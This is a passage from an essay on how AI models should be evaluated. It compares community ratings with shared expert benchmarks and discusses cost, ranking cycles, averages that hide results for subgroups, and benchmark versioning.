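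Proper confirmation would come from the companies and governments themselves. A developer could name the failed test in a model's release documents, explain what the developer changed and give the scores before and after. A government could publish the evaluation beside the contract it influenced. Such records would also show when an institution saw a bad score and decided to do nothing.

### The case for one test made by experts

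A developer that receives different verdicts from fifty communities may reasonably ask for a single test that everyone accepts. "Humanity's Last Exam", which presents a set of difficult academic questions, says that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions". A specialist can check the answers to such questions, whatever the developer or the public would prefer, so anyone can run the same test on two models and compare the results. Branford and Kraft themselves accept that science needs some shared standards.

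Once experts have written such a test, marking it costs very little, but community ratings have to be paid for again with every new model. At Samiksha's rate of 20 rupees a task, having one person rate a model's answers to the pilot's 810 questions would cost 16,200 rupees, or about $190. The 23,785 questions in the larger version would cost around $5,500. A large company could afford this more easily than a small charity, but either would have to wait for the ratings. Automated judges are faster, but they agreed poorly with Samiksha's raters.

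Community results can also be impossible to combine. Imagine that three communities rank three chatbots.

| Community | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Two of the three communities prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever chatbot a developer picks, a majority of communities would prefer another. Averaging the communities' scores would produce a winner, but this assumes that a 4 from one community means the same as a 4 from another.

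The average score on a common test can hide the same conflict. Suppose 95 of its 100 questions concern rich countries and 5 concern rural India. One model gets 90 percent of the first group right and 20 percent of the second, for a total of 86.5 percent. Another gets 85 percent of both groups right, for a total of 85 percent. The first model ranks higher, but a rural health charity should choose the second. Publishing a separate score for each group would reveal the difference with little extra work, but only if somebody had thought to include the rural questions.

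Expert tests also become less useful over time, because models become too good for them and test questions leak into training data. But when a community keeps improving its definitions, old scores become hard to compare with new ones. A model's score under the first Dutch quality scale, for instance, does little to predict its score under the third.

Experts and communities could divide the work, as Hamna and colleagues propose for health answers. Each community could also publish numbered versions of its test and keep the old ones. When it changed a definition, it would run the same models on both versions for a while to see how much of any change in scores came from the models and how much from the new definition.
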